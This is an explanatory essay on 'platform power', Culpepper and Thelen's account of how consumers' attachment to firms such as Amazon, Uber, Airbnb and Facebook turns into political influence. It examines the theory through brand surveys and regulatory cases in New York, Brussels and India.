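# Platform power: how consumers' attachment to a company becomes political influence, and whether AI developers have it

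## What platform power is and how it differs from lobbying

Platform power is the political influence that a large intermediary company has because many consumers rely on its service and would resent rules that threaten it. The political scientists Pepper Culpepper and Kathleen Thelen gave the phrase this meaning in *Are We All Amazon Primed?* (2019). They argued that a handful of American technology companies, including Amazon, Google, Facebook and Uber, have customers whom elected politicians are afraid to annoy, an advantage most businesses lack. If people come to depend on AI assistants as they depend on Google search, the same protection may extend to frontier AI developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

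Culpepper and Thelen began by asking why politicians in rich democracies were deferring to these companies, when the usual explanations for deference to business did not seem to apply.

One usual explanation for technology companies' political influence is money. Internet companies spent $50 million on lobbying in the United States in 2017, three times what they had spent in 2009. Amazon alone spent roughly $13 million, up from $2.5 million five years earlier. The technology companies and their employees were also large campaign donors, mostly to Democrats, and the companies lobbied hard in Brussels. Culpepper and Thelen accept all of this, but argue that the companies have an advantage before any lobbying begins, because few politicians want to be responsible for taking away next-day delivery. The lobbying figures are a little awkward for this argument, since a company that could simply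 count on its customers' goodwill would have less reason to multiply its lobbying budget by five in five years.

The other usual explanation for corporate influence is that companies provide jobs and investment. The case that platform power is something new is stronger here, at least for some of the firms. Google and Facebook employ relatively few people for their size, and few people expect them to stop investing in their own products over an unfavorable regulation. The case is weaker for Amazon, which is a large employer, and American cities competed to host its new headquarters.

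### Lobbying, investment and quiet politics

Political scientists call the first of these explanations instrumental power, which is the influence business gains through deliberate political action such as lobbying, donations and supplying expertise. Bribes and backroom favours are crude forms of it, but much of the recent research that Culpepper and Thelen draw on concerns information. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a pro-business group, gives state legislators policy information they would otherwise lack, and corporate interests influence what congressional staff believe voters in their districts want.

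The second explanation is structural power, the influence that business has because politicians fear it will invest less or leave, which would reduce employment and growth. Its best-known theorist is the American political scientist Charles Lindblom. In 1976 he and Robert Dahl admitted that their earlier work had been wrong to treat business as one interest group among others, because it held a "distinctive privileged position". The chapter *Business, power, policy and politics* reproduces the passage.

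Lindblom later described the mechanism behind that position as a "punishing recoil". *Lindblom on The Market As Prison* (Farrelly, 2007) illustrates it with a government that considers doubling the minimum wage overnight. The government can order employers to pay the new wage, but in a market economy it has to induce them to keep hiring or to build the next factory. If enough of them hire fewer people or put their money elsewhere, unemployment rises and growth slows. Politicians can see this coming, so no party proposes the increase, even if no employer has threatened or met with them.

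The prospect of lower investment deters politicians only if they believe in it, as Fairfield (2016) points out in *Structural Power in Latin America*, and even expert economists disagree about how a given reform will affect investment. Her example is Chile, where business owners in the top 1% received more than a fifth of national income and paid average effective tax rates of roughly 15%. In 2014 President Michelle Bachelet proposed to tax them more heavily. Business owners warned of a slowdown, and the government gave way on core parts of the bill. A student leader complained that the people predicting the slump were the same people who would cause it by not investing. Fairfield adds that lobbying and media access make such warnings easier to believe, so lobbying strengthens this kind of power in practice, although the two are distinct in theory.

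Structural power also varies from firm to firm, and the bank rescues of 2008 show why. Culpepper and Raphael Reinke, whose research the political science site Good Authority summarises, compared the American and British plans. US Treasury Secretary Hank Paulson got every major bank to take state capital, including healthy ones that did not want it. When the head of Wells Fargo objected, Paulson pointed at the bank regulators in the room. British officials also wanted HSBC in their plan, but it refused. HSBC had large deposits abroad and could risk a quarrel with London, whereas the American banks made most of their money at home. Culpepper's *Structural Power and Contemporary Politics* (2016) argues more generally that states and large firms depend on each other, and that either side can have the upper hand.

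By that measure, Google and Facebook should be fairly easy to discipline, because a company that makes its money from American or European users cannot take them with it to a friendlier country. If governments still hesitate, the fear of lost investment is probably not the main reason.

Platform companies also depart from a habit of big business that Culpepper had earlier called quiet politics. His *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) examines the rules on hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against its managers' wishes. Takeovers can mean mass layoffs, yet voters rarely follow the subject and parties mostly leave it alone. Managers therefore get to write the rules themselves, helped by their expertise and legislators' deference. The review *Quiet politics* (2011) recounts one of his cases, in which a Dutch committee dominated by managers protected what mattered most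 to them, their defences against takeover.

These advantages shrink once the public starts paying attention. Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, pointed to Switzerland, where a largely united business community still lost popular votes on immigration and executive pay. So an ordinary company prefers private meetings with regulators to parliamentary hearings, and prefers to stay out of the newspapers. He also observed that single companies were overtaking business associations as political actors, and that his field, used to thinking of business as an interest group, knew little about how individual companies operate.

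A company with platform power has less to fear from public attention. It can practice quiet politics as well as any other company, but on some issues it prefers a public dispute because it expects the public to take its side. Much of what is new in Culpepper and Thelen's 2019 article is its account of companies that may get their way because of what voters want. Older theories explain how business prevails when voters are not paying attention or when they want something else.

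### The definition and its conditions

Culpepper and Thelen use the term "platform firm" for a company that connects people who want to deal with one another and sets the terms on which they do it. Uber connects riders with drivers, Airbnb travellers with hosts, and Amazon buyers with sellers. Google and Facebook connect people to information, to each other and to advertisers. A platform firm collects data on its users, which helps it run the market it has made and makes it hard for new rivals to compete. Other businesses also come to depend on it. Many merchants now have hardly any way to reach shoppers online except through Amazon.

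Most platform firms have no platform power. A firm needs economic scale to have it, though the scale "need not reach monopoly proportions". Culpepper and Thelen also call market power a necessary condition, which is consistent with this if market power comes in degrees. Uber could matter politically in a city where it still had competitors, but it had to be big enough that a great many residents would notice if it vanished.

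Platform power requires a direct link to users as well as scale. A company could control the world supply of some industrial valve and have no public following. Culpepper and Thelen contrast today's platforms with the railways. A nineteenth-century household might depend on rail freight for its bread and coal without ever dealing with the railway, whereas someone who orders a car from a phone knows which company sent it. The link also lets the company contact its users directly, since the app that summons the car can carry a message about a city council vote.

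The service must also be so much a part of people's routines that they would have to rearrange them to do without it. Culpepper and Thelen think this appreciation "verging on dependence" turns market power into political influence. Thelen said in an interview, Good Authority's *Uber wants to limit its drivers' rights in California*, that every firm has to keep its customers, but that the allegiance platform companies enjoy goes well beyond brand loyalty.

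Finally, users must be able to punish politicians. Culpepper and Thelen expect that Tencent and Alibaba have disrupted corporate power in China too, but they think the influence they describe probably requires representative democracy. Even in a democracy, users must live where they can vote against the politicians making the decision. Airbnb's guests vote somewhere other than the city they are visiting, so its mayor has little reason to worry about them.

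Culpepper and Thelen set no threshold for any of these conditions, such as how many users a firm needs or how dependent those users must be. An observer could therefore reason in a circle, concluding that a technology company had platform power because it won a political fight, then citing that power to explain the win. To avoid this, researchers need to measure attachment separately from political success, using evidence gathered before the fight or without regard to it.

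### Steel, Lego and electricity

To show what is distinctive about the combination, Culpepper and Thelen compare platform firms with three other kinds of company.

U.S. Steel had the scale for platform power. Much of the economy ran on its steel, so consumers depended on the company whether they knew it or not. But they felt no affection for it and had no sense that it was doing them a favour. A politician who went after U.S. Steel might have worried about mills and jobs, but did not have to worry about upsetting consumers who were attached to the company.

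Lego, by contrast, is a company that people love but don't rely on in their daily lives. A new rule on plastic toys might irritate parents, but it would not disrupt how they shop, travel or find information.

Electricity is the most instructive of the three, because people depend on it at least as much as they depend on Amazon. Everyone needs the grid, if only to charge the phone they use to reach the platforms. Yet this dependence works against the company. "Who loves their electricity company? No one," Culpepper and Thelen write. A household with only one possible supplier knows that the supplier could raise its prices, so it wants the state to oversee the company. Politicians who regulate the power company are therefore siding with its customers.

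Amazon's customers depend on it, as electricity customers depend on their supplier, but they see it as an improvement on going to a shop and paying more there. Uber's riders see it as an improvement on taxis. When a regulator steps in, these customers tend to see a threat to the service, whereas electricity customers see protection from the supplier. Culpepper and Thelen use the term "consumer-platform alliance" for this usually unspoken alignment of users with a platform firm against regulation that threatens the service.

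The argument therefore rests heavily on affection, because people who rely on a company may demand regulation or resist it, depending on how they feel about the company. Culpepper and Thelen's evidence for this affection is mostly brand rankings and trust surveys from around 2018, which is thin support for such an important part of the argument. People's feelings can also change while they still rely on the company. Culpepper and Thelen seem aware of this, since they say that platforms feel like liberation "at least at this stage in their development". If Amazon used its position to raise prices, it would start to look like the power company, and its customers might start to want the state to regulate it, as electricity customers do.

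The comparison also makes consumers sound more hostile to regulation than they may be. A rule that gave people control over their data, or helped a competitor enter the market, need not slow deliveries. Culpepper and Thelen concede that in theory consumers have no reason to oppose such a rule and might welcome it. They acknowledge that it is a simplification to assume consumers are generally averse to regulating these companies, but defend the assumption partly with research showing that people who say they value privacy will often trade it for a slightly lower price. The theory therefore applies best to rules that would visibly make the service more expensive, slower or unavailable, and much less to a reporting requirement that no user would notice.

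### Is it power if people like it?

An obvious objection to the idea of platform power is that if voters like Uber and politicians leave Uber alone, representative government seems to be working as it should. Scholars of structural power have usually asked for proof that business got its way against real opposition, from the public or from inside government. Culpepper and Thelen admit that platform firms mostly fail that test, because these firms exercise their influence together with the public.

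Part of their answer is that the influence keeps politicians from even considering certain policies, so voters never hear the case for them and never get to choose. Political theorists call this the second face of power, the ability to keep a question off the agenda rather than win once it is there. Lock-in also matters, because someone who stays with a platform to avoid the nuisance of leaving is not endorsing it, but politicians may mistake this for support.

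The same person can approach an issue with a consumer identity, as a buyer seeking low prices and convenience, or with a citizen identity, as a member of a political community. A shopper who likes next-day delivery may also, on reflection, dislike the warehouse conditions that make it possible. Culpepper and Thelen argue that shoppers rarely reflect on this, because doing so would mean accepting some of the blame. A politician who judges public opinion by what people buy therefore counts their preferences as consumers but misses their preferences as citizens.

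The answer about the agenda is the better of the two, but it is harder to check because a bill that nobody drafted leaves no record. It also doesn't fully answer the objection, since a legislator who drops a proposal because constituents would hate it may simply be doing the job well. Platform power would differ from ordinary responsiveness if legislators held back from rules that most voters would have accepted had they known the costs and benefits.

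### From attachment to breakdown

The argument has four steps. The first is that people become attached to a company. They use its service until it becomes a habit and then almost a necessity, and they come to like and trust the company.

Attachment has political consequences only if politicians notice it and fear it. The second link is therefore anticipatory deference, a politician's decision not to propose or support a rule because they expect a backlash, made before anyone has protested. This closely resembles Lindblom's recoil, a comparison Culpepper and Thelen make themselves. In both cases the influence arises from the firm's normal business and depends on what the politician expects to happen. But Lindblom's politician fears a closed factory and an economy in decline, while a politician facing a platform fears angry constituents who can no longer get a cheap ride home.

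When deference fails and a rule is under consideration, the company can turn to user mobilisation, the third link, by getting its users to contact officials, sign petitions or vote in support of its position. Culpepper and Thelen expect platform companies to do this more readily than other large firms, because these companies think they can win. Culpepper and Thelen also expect mobilisation to work less well in an insulated venue, meaning a court, competition authority or expert regulator whose decision-makers do not depend directly on voters.

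The second and third links are hard to study because a platform has no reason to mobilise consumers when politicians already defer to it. The campaigns that reporters and researchers can observe are therefore the cases in which some politician was not deterred. Counting how often platforms win those campaigns may understate their influence, since the count leaves out the cases in which politicians never challenged them. But the lack of visible evidence in those cases could also make the theory look stronger than it is, because people can credit platforms with influence they never had.

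Finally, platform power can break down. User support amounts to a permissive consensus, a broadly favourable public mood that leaves a firm free to act until an issue turns the public against it. Culpepper and Thelen expect that to happen when an issue sets users' interests directly against the company's, or when it leads people to think as citizens rather than as consumers. Their most testable prediction follows from this. A platform company that loses a large part of consumers' confidence should start losing regulatory battles even if its share price and market share hold up, which a theory of market power alone would not predict.

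Culpepper and Thelen call their work "primarily conceptual" and say that platform power is too recent to test systematically. They illustrate the idea with cases, including Uber in the United States and Denmark, Airbnb in New York, and Facebook's attempt to offer a free, limited internet service in India. To their credit, they include cases that the company lost. But they chose the cases as illustrations, so these cannot show how often platform power operates or how much influence it adds to what companies already get from their money and the jobs they provide.

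Some of the cases also involve more than one kind of power. In 2011 Amazon backed a referendum to overturn a California law that would have made it collect sales tax. It used instrumental power by putting millions of dollars into the effort. It also appealed to structural power, campaigning under the slogan "More Jobs Not Taxes" while its head of public policy talked about unemployment and investment. Shoppers' dislike of paying sales tax presumably helped, but the episode doesn't show how much. Uber's later threat to pull out of California, which Good Authority describes, was also mixed. It resembled an investor's threat to leave in Lindblom's theory, except that much of the harm would have fallen on riders.

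The 2019 article does not offer the evidence needed to tell these influences apart. That would take a comparison of places where users' attachment differs but the lobbying money and the jobs at stake are much the same, or cases where attachment collapses while everything else about the company stays the same.

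## How convenience turns into attachment and dependence

In the early 2000s an Amazon customer might have bought a book or a CD from the company a few times a year. Twenty years later the same customer might look at products on its site several times a day, watch its television programmes in the evening and ask Alexa, its voice assistant, to play music. Emily West, a communication scholar who wrote *Buy Now*, a book about Amazon and its customers, describes this change in *How Amazon Branded Convenience and Normalized Monopoly*, an interview in The MIT Press Reader. She is most interested in how such frequent contact produced trust and, in many customers, something like affection. Platform power depends on contact turning into attachment in this way.

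### From low prices to lock-in

Attachment and dependence start with low prices and ease of use. American law helped Amazon on price. Under a 1992 Supreme Court ruling, states could tax sales only by retailers with a physical presence there, so for years Amazon could sell across much of the country without adding the tax that local shops had to charge. Culpepper and Thelen think this sort of head start was common. Platform firms entered markets before governments had written rules for them, and were already large by the time the rules came.

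West puts more weight on the service. Amazon at times spent money on delivery and customer service rather than advertising, and it tried to make every contact fast, predictable and easy. People came to trust it because their orders arrived. This is a fairly ordinary way to win customers, and on its own it would have made Amazon only a popular shop.

It went further partly because of network effects, where a service becomes more useful as more people join it. The effect is easiest to see in messaging. In interviews for YouGov's *Best Brand Rankings 2026* (2026), Americans who liked WhatsApp had few complaints about the app but had trouble persuading other people to use it. The effect is less direct at Amazon. Shoppers do not care how many other shoppers there are, but merchants do, and the wider choice that merchants bring attracts more shoppers.

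Data add to Amazon's advantage. It knows what people search for, buy and watch, and it uses this to recommend products, sell advertising and compete with the merchants on its own site. Its search results can also steer shoppers toward whatever earns it the most. So the same data can improve the service or work against the customer, who will rarely be able to tell which is happening.

Finally, leaving becomes a nuisance. Amazon already has the customer's card number and address, and the customer would have to enter both again at a new shop. Prime, Amazon's paid membership, matters more. West gives an estimate of 153 million Prime members in the United States. A member who finds a better lamp on another site will often have to wait longer for it or pay for shipping, so many members stop looking at other sites. West points out that this is odd, because online shopping is good for comparing prices.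 She calls the customer who lets Amazon do the choosing a "served self", in contrast to an older ideal of the shopper who looks around and decides.

Alternatives to the platform also decline. Walmart and Target could afford to try to match Amazon's delivery times, but most small retailers could not, and many of them now sell through Amazon even though they dislike its fees.

Amazon's shoppers don't seem "essentially locked in", which is how Culpepper and Thelen say consumers can end up. Ordering from Walmart takes a few minutes, and nothing prevents multi-homing, the use of several competing services at once. Most Prime members stay for a collection of small advantages, each of which they could give up. The merchants are much closer to being locked in, because their income depends on reaching Amazon's customers. But West reports that merchants and warehouse workers tend to find the company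 ruthless, so the people who depend most on Amazon seem to like it less than its shoppers do.

Customers see little of this, and West thinks Amazon hides it deliberately. She calls the effect "distribution fetishism", adapting Karl Marx's argument that people treat a product's price as a natural property and forget the labour behind it. Amazon tells customers when a parcel left and how many stops away the van is, but not which warehouses the parcel passed through or which company employs the driver. Customers therefore think about when the parcel will arrive, which helps to keep their identity as consumers ahead of their identity as citizens. West believes the pandemic weakened the effect because people heard about supply chains and about warehouse workers at risk of infection. Amazon had by then opened some warehouses to visitors, but on the tours West took, the guides talked more about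 computing than about labour.

She also argues that Alexa's offer to know its owner well creates a sense of care and even intimacy between the customer and the brand. She is interpreting Amazon's branding, not measuring what owners feel. Many people presumably talk to a speaker every day without feeling anything about the company that made it.

### Sears, supermarkets and the law on low prices

American retailers attracted consumers with low prices and home delivery long before Amazon did. Thelen's book *Attention, Shoppers!*, summarised in MIT News' *Supersize me* on its release in April 2025, goes back to the mail-order catalogues of the late nineteenth century. Sears grew with the help of the Postal Service, which delivered its goods and sold money orders to customers without bank accounts. By the 1930s the country had 130,000 chain stores, and the A&P supermarket company owned more than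 15,000 of them. In the Ciampi Institute interview *Consumers and citizens*, Thelen says that Amazon and other technology companies use some of the same tactics, but with far more data and on a global scale.

This history makes platform power look a little less new, because Sears also had a direct link to its customers. But a phone, unlike a catalogue, makes the contact constant and lets the company reply within seconds. The chains' popularity only partly protected them. Small shopkeepers fought them during the Depression, especially in the South and West, and discounters had to get around unfriendly laws by finding more welcoming states or, in some cases, breaking the rules.

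Over the longer run, American law favoured the big retailers. Thelen says antitrust law, which is supposed to stop companies from abusing their size, was lenient toward large corporations and harsh toward cooperatives, which might have offered shoppers and producers an alternative. Since the 1960s, most antitrust thinking has judged companies by "consumer welfare", which in practice has mostly meant price, so large retailers that sell cheaply do well by that standard.

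One of the main ways to sell cheaply is to pay workers less, or to push suppliers to cut prices until they pay their own workers less. Thelen and the legal scholar Sabeel Rahman argued in 2019 that the law's focus on consumer prices helped put consumers and investors on the same side, against labour. Shoppers got low prices and investors got a company that could keep growing, while the law did little to protect employees.

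Many of those employees are also the shoppers. In the United States 22.6% of employees earn two-thirds of the median wage or less, compared with 13.9% in the other countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich economies. About three-quarters of American retail workers earn that little. Thelen describes the result as a "deep equilibrium", in which people on low wages need low-cost retailers to make ends meet. A law that raised prices would hurt them at once. If it also raised wages, it might leave them better off, but to support it they would have to believe that the raise would come and would outlast the price increases.

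This dependence comes from the household budget rather than from an app, and it applies to Walmart at least as much as to Amazon. In 2019 Culpepper and Thelen distinguished the two companies, arguing that Walmart appeals to its customers on price whereas people have a deeper relationship with Amazon. Thelen's later history makes that difference look smaller. It also suggests that Amazon's customers in Europe may depend less on its prices, because governments there regulate shopping hours and European law has tended to be more favourable to manufacturers and labour.

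### Liking, trust, habit and dependence

Culpepper and Thelen describe consumers' attachment to platforms as love, trust and dependence, and say that in many cases consumers are "effectively captive". They write that once a platform is large, dependence holds the alliance together more than loyalty does. But they treat trust as decisive when they predict what happens to platforms that lose consumers' confidence. Both can be true only if dependence and trust have different effects, and the theory would be clearer if it separated them. The predictions below rest on what the words mean and some guesswork about voters, and Culpepper and Thelen do not test them in their 2019 article.

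Liking is a favourable feeling about a company. Someone who likes Lego will probably take its side in a dispute they know nothing about, and may tell a pollster so. They are unlikely to write to a legislator about it, because they have little at stake.

People who trust a company believe it will behave properly when nobody is checking. This trust is likely to make them think regulation is unnecessary, but not that it is harmful. Someone who trusts Google with their searches may not see the point of a privacy law, but has no strong reason to fight it. Trust is also likely to be the part of attachment most vulnerable to scandal, because a scandal is evidence that the trust was misplaced.

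People can use a service out of habit without having an opinion about it. Those who open the Amazon app without thinking are probably not following a bill about Amazon. If they use it only out of habit, they are likely to stay silent until the service changes, then be briefly irritated, and quite possibly form a new habit after a few weeks. A politician who could wait that long would have little to fear from them.

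A person depends on a service if doing without it would be a serious hardship, whatever they feel about the company. Dependence should produce the strongest reactions to regulation, but whether users side with the company will vary with the rule. A hospital cleaner who finishes work at two in the morning and has no way home except Uber would oppose a ban on it. For the same reason, she might well support a cap on its night fares. Dependent users are thus good allies for a company fighting a rule that threatens its service, but not when the rule protects them from the company. The company therefore has a strong reason to present rules that protect its users as threats to the service.

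Amazon has some of all four, in proportions that probably vary by customer. A disabled customer who cannot easily get to a shop depends on Amazon in a way that someone with a supermarket across the road does not, but if both order every week, sales figures would not distinguish them.

### What the popularity surveys measure

Culpepper and Thelen's own evidence concerns liking and trust. Platforms took five of the top six places in the polling company YouGov's 2018 ranking of global brands, with Samsung in third. The five brands belonged to three companies, since Google owned YouTube and Facebook owned WhatsApp. Ikea came seventh and Lego tenth, so a company could rank high even if people could manage without it.

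The 2026 edition is based on more than six million interviews that YouGov conducted in 28 countries during 2025. Samsung is now second, adidas fifth and Nike sixth.

| Platform brand | Rank in 2018 | Rank in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 1 | 4 |
| YouTube | 2 | 3 |
| WhatsApp | 4 | 1 |
| Facebook | 5 | 49 |
| Amazon | 6 | 24 |

The comparison is rough because a global average depends on which countries are included, and Amazon has no local shopping site in several of the 28. YouGov also ranks Amazon Prime as a separate brand, in 15th place. Even so, Facebook fell too far for the rough comparison to explain it. WhatsApp, which has the same owner, is at the top of the list, so people seem to be fond of a service rather than the company behind it. That could matter in politics, because users of a company's best-loved product may not feel attacked when a legislator takes on the company. Uber,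 one of the main cases in the 2019 article, appears in neither the 2018 top ten nor the 2026 top fifty.

Amazon is still the top brand in the United States. Among the ten leading American brands, it has the highest scores for satisfaction (63.1), value for money and willingness to recommend. It ranks only sixth on general impression, behind Band-Aid, M&M's and Dawn washing-up liquid, among others. It scores 37.2 on reputation, which YouGov measures by asking whether people would be proud or embarrassed to work for the company. That score is weak evidence that people disapprove of conditions in Amazon's warehouses, because Dawn scores even lower and few people have strong views about working conditions there. Together, the scores suggest that Americans are very pleased with what Amazon does for them and somewhat less warm about the company itself.

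Culpepper and Thelen measured trust using a survey by the public relations firm Edelman, which asks people whether they trust companies in various industries "to do what is right". In 2018, 74% trusted the technology sector, and the figure had stayed between 73% and 75% since 2014. It was 76% in the 2024 survey, according to the World Economic Forum (2024). It then fell three points worldwide between the 2025 and 2026 surveys, according to *Trust in tech companies dropped globally*, an article by Jones (2026) on the news site Semafor. No industry in the 2026 survey scored above 73%. Trust in technology has changed much less since 2018 than the ranks of Facebook and Amazon have.

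The sector figure is weak evidence about platforms, though. Edelman (2026) counts social media as a separate industry, and only 50% of people trust it, the lowest score of the seventeen industries surveyed. Between 63% and 73% trust each of the other sixteen, so trusting an industry is normal and does not imply a special bond. Trust in technology companies also varies greatly by country. Jones notes that it is around 30 points higher in China than in the United States, yet Chinese voters cannot use elections to defend those companies.

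Neither survey includes a question about whether people could do without the service. YouGov's satisfaction score is the closest measure, but how satisfied customers are doesn't show how easily they could replace the service. Use can even rise while opinion worsens. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that Americans were becoming more negative about artificial intelligence while finding more reasons to use it.

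### The privacy paradox

Researchers call it a privacy paradox when people say they value their privacy but then trade it away. Culpepper and Thelen, citing a 2017 review by Kokolakis, count this paradox as a reason to expect consumers to resist regulation. If people act as though convenience matters more than privacy, a politician would be unwise to rely on what they say in surveys.

This inference is weak because shopping and voting offer different choices. A person who refuses to have Alexa in the house loses the service and gains only a little privacy, because Amazon still knows what she buys. A privacy law could change the terms for everyone and let her keep the speaker. She can sensibly accept the current deal and vote for a better one, just as a tenant can pay a high rent and vote for rent control. The paradox is good evidence that people won't pay much for privacy one purchase at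 a time, but weak evidence that they would oppose a privacy law.

West thinks most customers know that Amazon collects a great deal of information about them and are resigned rather than indifferent, having concluded that they can do nothing about it. In her view, Amazon encourages this resignation by presenting surveillance as part of what makes its services personal and convenient. She also finds that customers have only a vague idea of what happens to the information. They generally believe that Amazon sells it, but Amazon guards it closely and sells advertisers the chance to reach the right customers.

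Indifferent and resigned customers shop in the same way, but they would probably respond differently to a privacy bill. Resigned customers might support it if they thought it could pass, while indifferent ones would ignore it or worry about the price of Prime. Culpepper and Thelen, drawing on the legal scholar Lior Strahilevitz, add that people who care little about privacy may end up on the companies' side by default, without ever having thought about data protection law. West's account of resignation is plausible but includes no figures for how many customers belong in each group.

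People can use a company's services without trusting it. In October 2018 *Fortune* commissioned a survey on which companies people trusted with their personal data. Amazon came first, with 49% expressing at least a fair amount of trust, and Facebook came last, with 22%. Both had enormous numbers of users, many of whom must have been handing over their data without much confidence in what would happen to it.

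A better test of loyalty would be to offer customers an alternative that was just as fast and cheap but collected less data, and see who switched. Those who switched would have been staying only because they had nothing better. It would be harder to tell whether the rest were loyal, because if West is right about the "served self", some of them would never have looked at the alternative.

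## Why politicians hold back, and where they do not

A legislator considering a rule for Amazon or Uber has no good way of knowing how many customers are loyal to the company and how many would happily switch. But she can easily picture a slower delivery or a more expensive ride, followed by a news story that names her. Culpepper and Thelen think platform power mostly works this way, "in the minds of politicians", before any lobbyist contacts them.

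Suppose a city councillor wants to limit the number of Uber cars because they clog the centre. If the limit works, traffic moves slightly faster for everybody and hardly anyone thanks her. But it hurts particular people at particular moments, such as someone who used to get a car in four minutes at midnight and now has to wait in the rain. That person knows what has changed and can find out who changed it. She expects more blame than credit, so she works on parks instead, and Uber may never learn that she had the idea.

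This is anticipatory deference, an example of what Culpepper and Thelen, citing the political theorist Steven Lukes, call the second face of power. By dropping the limit, the councillor gave Uber the same result as if she had proposed it and lost, but without a debate or a recorded vote.

Politicians can also keep deferring to a company after the reasons for doing so have gone. If a councillor never proposes the limit, neither she nor her colleagues find out whether riders would have punished her. If they have all overestimated the riders' anger, they may go on doing so until bolder politicians in another city try the rule and survive the next election.

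### How many votes a rule might cost

A simple calculation, with figures invented for illustration, shows what the councillor has to guess:

*Expected votes lost = users who vote locally × share who notice the loss × share of those who change their vote*

Suppose 60,000 Uber riders vote in her city. If half of them notice the limit and 5% of those vote differently because of it, she loses 1,500 votes, which could decide a close local election. If a different service has 60,000 users in the city but only 2,000 of them vote there, she loses 50 votes at the same percentages, which would seldom change the result.

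How many votes the councillor would lose also depends on the kind of rule. If she only wanted Uber to publish its accident figures, perhaps 1% of riders would notice, and she would lose 30 votes instead of 1,500.

The share of people who would change their vote is the hardest number to guess. Few people choose a councillor because of taxi policy, and a rider who is furious in March may have forgotten about it by November. If the true share were 1%, the loss would fall from 1,500 votes to 300. A rider who switches to the councillor's opponent also changes the gap between them by two votes, twice as much as one who stays at home.

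The calculation leaves out the votes a councillor gains by backing a rule. If 3,000 taxi drivers and their relatives vote in the city, and half of them would switch to a councillor who took on Uber, she gains 1,500 votes, as many as she loses. A small group whose income is at stake can therefore offset a much larger group that would only be annoyed. But Uber's riders have an advantage over most consumers, because the company can reach them through its app and tell them whom to blame.

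### Uber's riders and Airbnb's guests

Culpepper and Thelen argue that mayors in many countries have regulated Airbnb more heavily than Uber because Airbnb's guests vote elsewhere, while most of Uber's customers live where they ride. Uber had a fairly warm reception in most American cities.

Many of Airbnb's opponents do vote in the cities where it operates. In New York they formed Share Better, a coalition of hotel unions, hotel industry leaders, tenants, senior citizens and affordable housing campaigners. These groups do not often agree, but together they spent $3 million on a campaign against taking homes off the market to rent them to tourists. Airbnb tried to rally its hosts in response, but too late. There were similar fights in San Francisco, New Orleans, Seattle and Berlin, and many of Airbnb's most profitable cities adopted rules on registration, taxes or the length of stays.

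New York later made its rules much stricter. In 2022 the City Council passed Local Law 18, which requires hosts to be present during a short stay. Airbnb's listings in the city fell by about 90% after the law took effect in 2023, according to The Real Deal's *Bill would reopen Airbnb to small homeowners across NYC* (2025). CBS News' *New NYC legislation could bring back some short-term rentals* says the law "all but banned" short-term rentals through sites like Airbnb.

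Hosts are the obvious exception to the argument that Airbnb has no local voters. They live in the city, and a host who loses rental income has more reason to change her vote than a rider who waits ten minutes longer for a car. Airbnb seems to have understood this, since it has organised hosts into clubs and, in New York, backed the homeowners' group RHOAR. It spent $150,000 on RHOAR's advertising and advocacy and $450,000 on a second homeowners' organisation, according to Gothamist's *Efforts to revive Airbnb in NYC are sputtering amid multi-million-dollar lobbying efforts*. The Real Deal reports that the company also spent nearly $4 million in the 2025 election cycle on council candidates and other allies.

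The homeowners and Airbnb wanted the council to relax the law for one- and two-family houses. One bill would have let owners host up to four guests and be away during the stay. Tenant groups again joined the hotel industry against it, and the hotel workers' union gave $75,000 to a housing group for community organising. State legislators warned the council in testimony that the bills would worsen the city's shortage of affordable housing (New York State Senate, 2025). Bloomberg's *Airbnb's NYC Comeback Dashed After Bill Easing Restrictions Dies* (2025) reported that the bill failed to reach the agenda for the council's last meeting of the year, in December 2025.

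The contrast between Uber and Airbnb fits the idea that politicians weigh how many of a company's users can vote for them, but other differences between the companies could also explain it. Airbnb competes with residents for housing, which almost everyone in New York worries about, and hotel workers have a powerful union, whereas Uber mainly hurt taxi owners and drivers. A city might have regulated Airbnb harder even if all its guests had been locals. A better test would follow one company across many places and check whether it is regulated more lightly where more of its users can vote. If votes matter, Uber should face stricter rules in a resort where most riders are tourists than in a commuter city of the same size.

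### Airbnb goes to Brussels

When Barcelona and Paris put pressure on Airbnb, the company took its case to the European Commission, the EU's executive body. Culpepper and Thelen explain that relatively few Barcelona residents need a cheap room in Barcelona, while many people across Europe do. The Commission responded with interpretive rulings that platforms did not have to share their data with local governments, and that cities needed the Commission's approval to limit how much housing people could rent out through platforms.

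Airbnb also benefited from seeming to speak for travellers. Michela Vuerich, who worked for the consumer group ANEC, complained that officials in meetings often treated the company as the voice of consumers, although it "obviously" represented only its own business.

This part of the argument is hard to reconcile with the rest of the theory. European tourists do not elect the Commission, so its officials had no votes to lose by disappointing them. Culpepper and Thelen themselves expect platform power to be weaker with officials who do not depend on voters. Airbnb's success in Brussels looks more like instrumental power, helped by a good reputation. The Commission must also protect the single European market against local barriers, which gave Airbnb an argument that would not have persuaded a city council. The company therefore had good reasons to prefer Brussels even if officials there never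 considered its guests.

### India's regulator and Free Basics

Most large companies prefer venues insulated from voters, because regulators value expertise and careful argument, while legislatures are more volatile. For a platform company, that insulation can be a disadvantage because it removes the threat that users will punish whoever makes the decision. Culpepper and Thelen's main example is Facebook's defeat in India.

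In 2015 Facebook was promoting Free Basics, a service that let customers of participating mobile networks use Facebook and a selection of other sites without data charges. Free Basics did not allow internet phone calls, and Facebook reserved the right to reject other services. Save the Internet, a loose coalition of technology workers and other young professionals, attacked it as a breach of net neutrality, the principle that networks should treat all content alike.

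Facebook responded with a publicity campaign. Culpepper and Thelen put its cost at $45 million, and Knowledge at Wharton puts it at 300 crore rupees, or about $44 million. Billboards promoted "digital equality", and the company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, asked in the *Times of India* who could possibly be against it. He had held a joint public event with the prime minister, Narendra Modi, at Facebook's headquarters that September.

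But the decision belonged to the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI). In December 2015 it asked for comments on whether networks should be allowed to charge different prices for different websites, how they could do so fairly, and how else people might get free access. Facebook urged its users to send the regulator a ready-made message. TRAI received 2.4 million submissions, its most ever, NDTV's *Trai Says Facebook's Actions Could Have Dangerous Ramifications for Policy Making* reported.

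About 1.89 million responses to the net neutrality consultation held by TRAI, India's telecom regulator, supported Facebook's Free Basics, according to TelecomTalk's *80% replies to TRAI consultation process on net neutrality follow Facebook templates*. That was almost four times the 484,000 that came from forums such as Save the Internet. Facebook said its users had sent 11 million responses and accused someone at the regulator of blocking its emails. TRAI disputed the 11 million figure.

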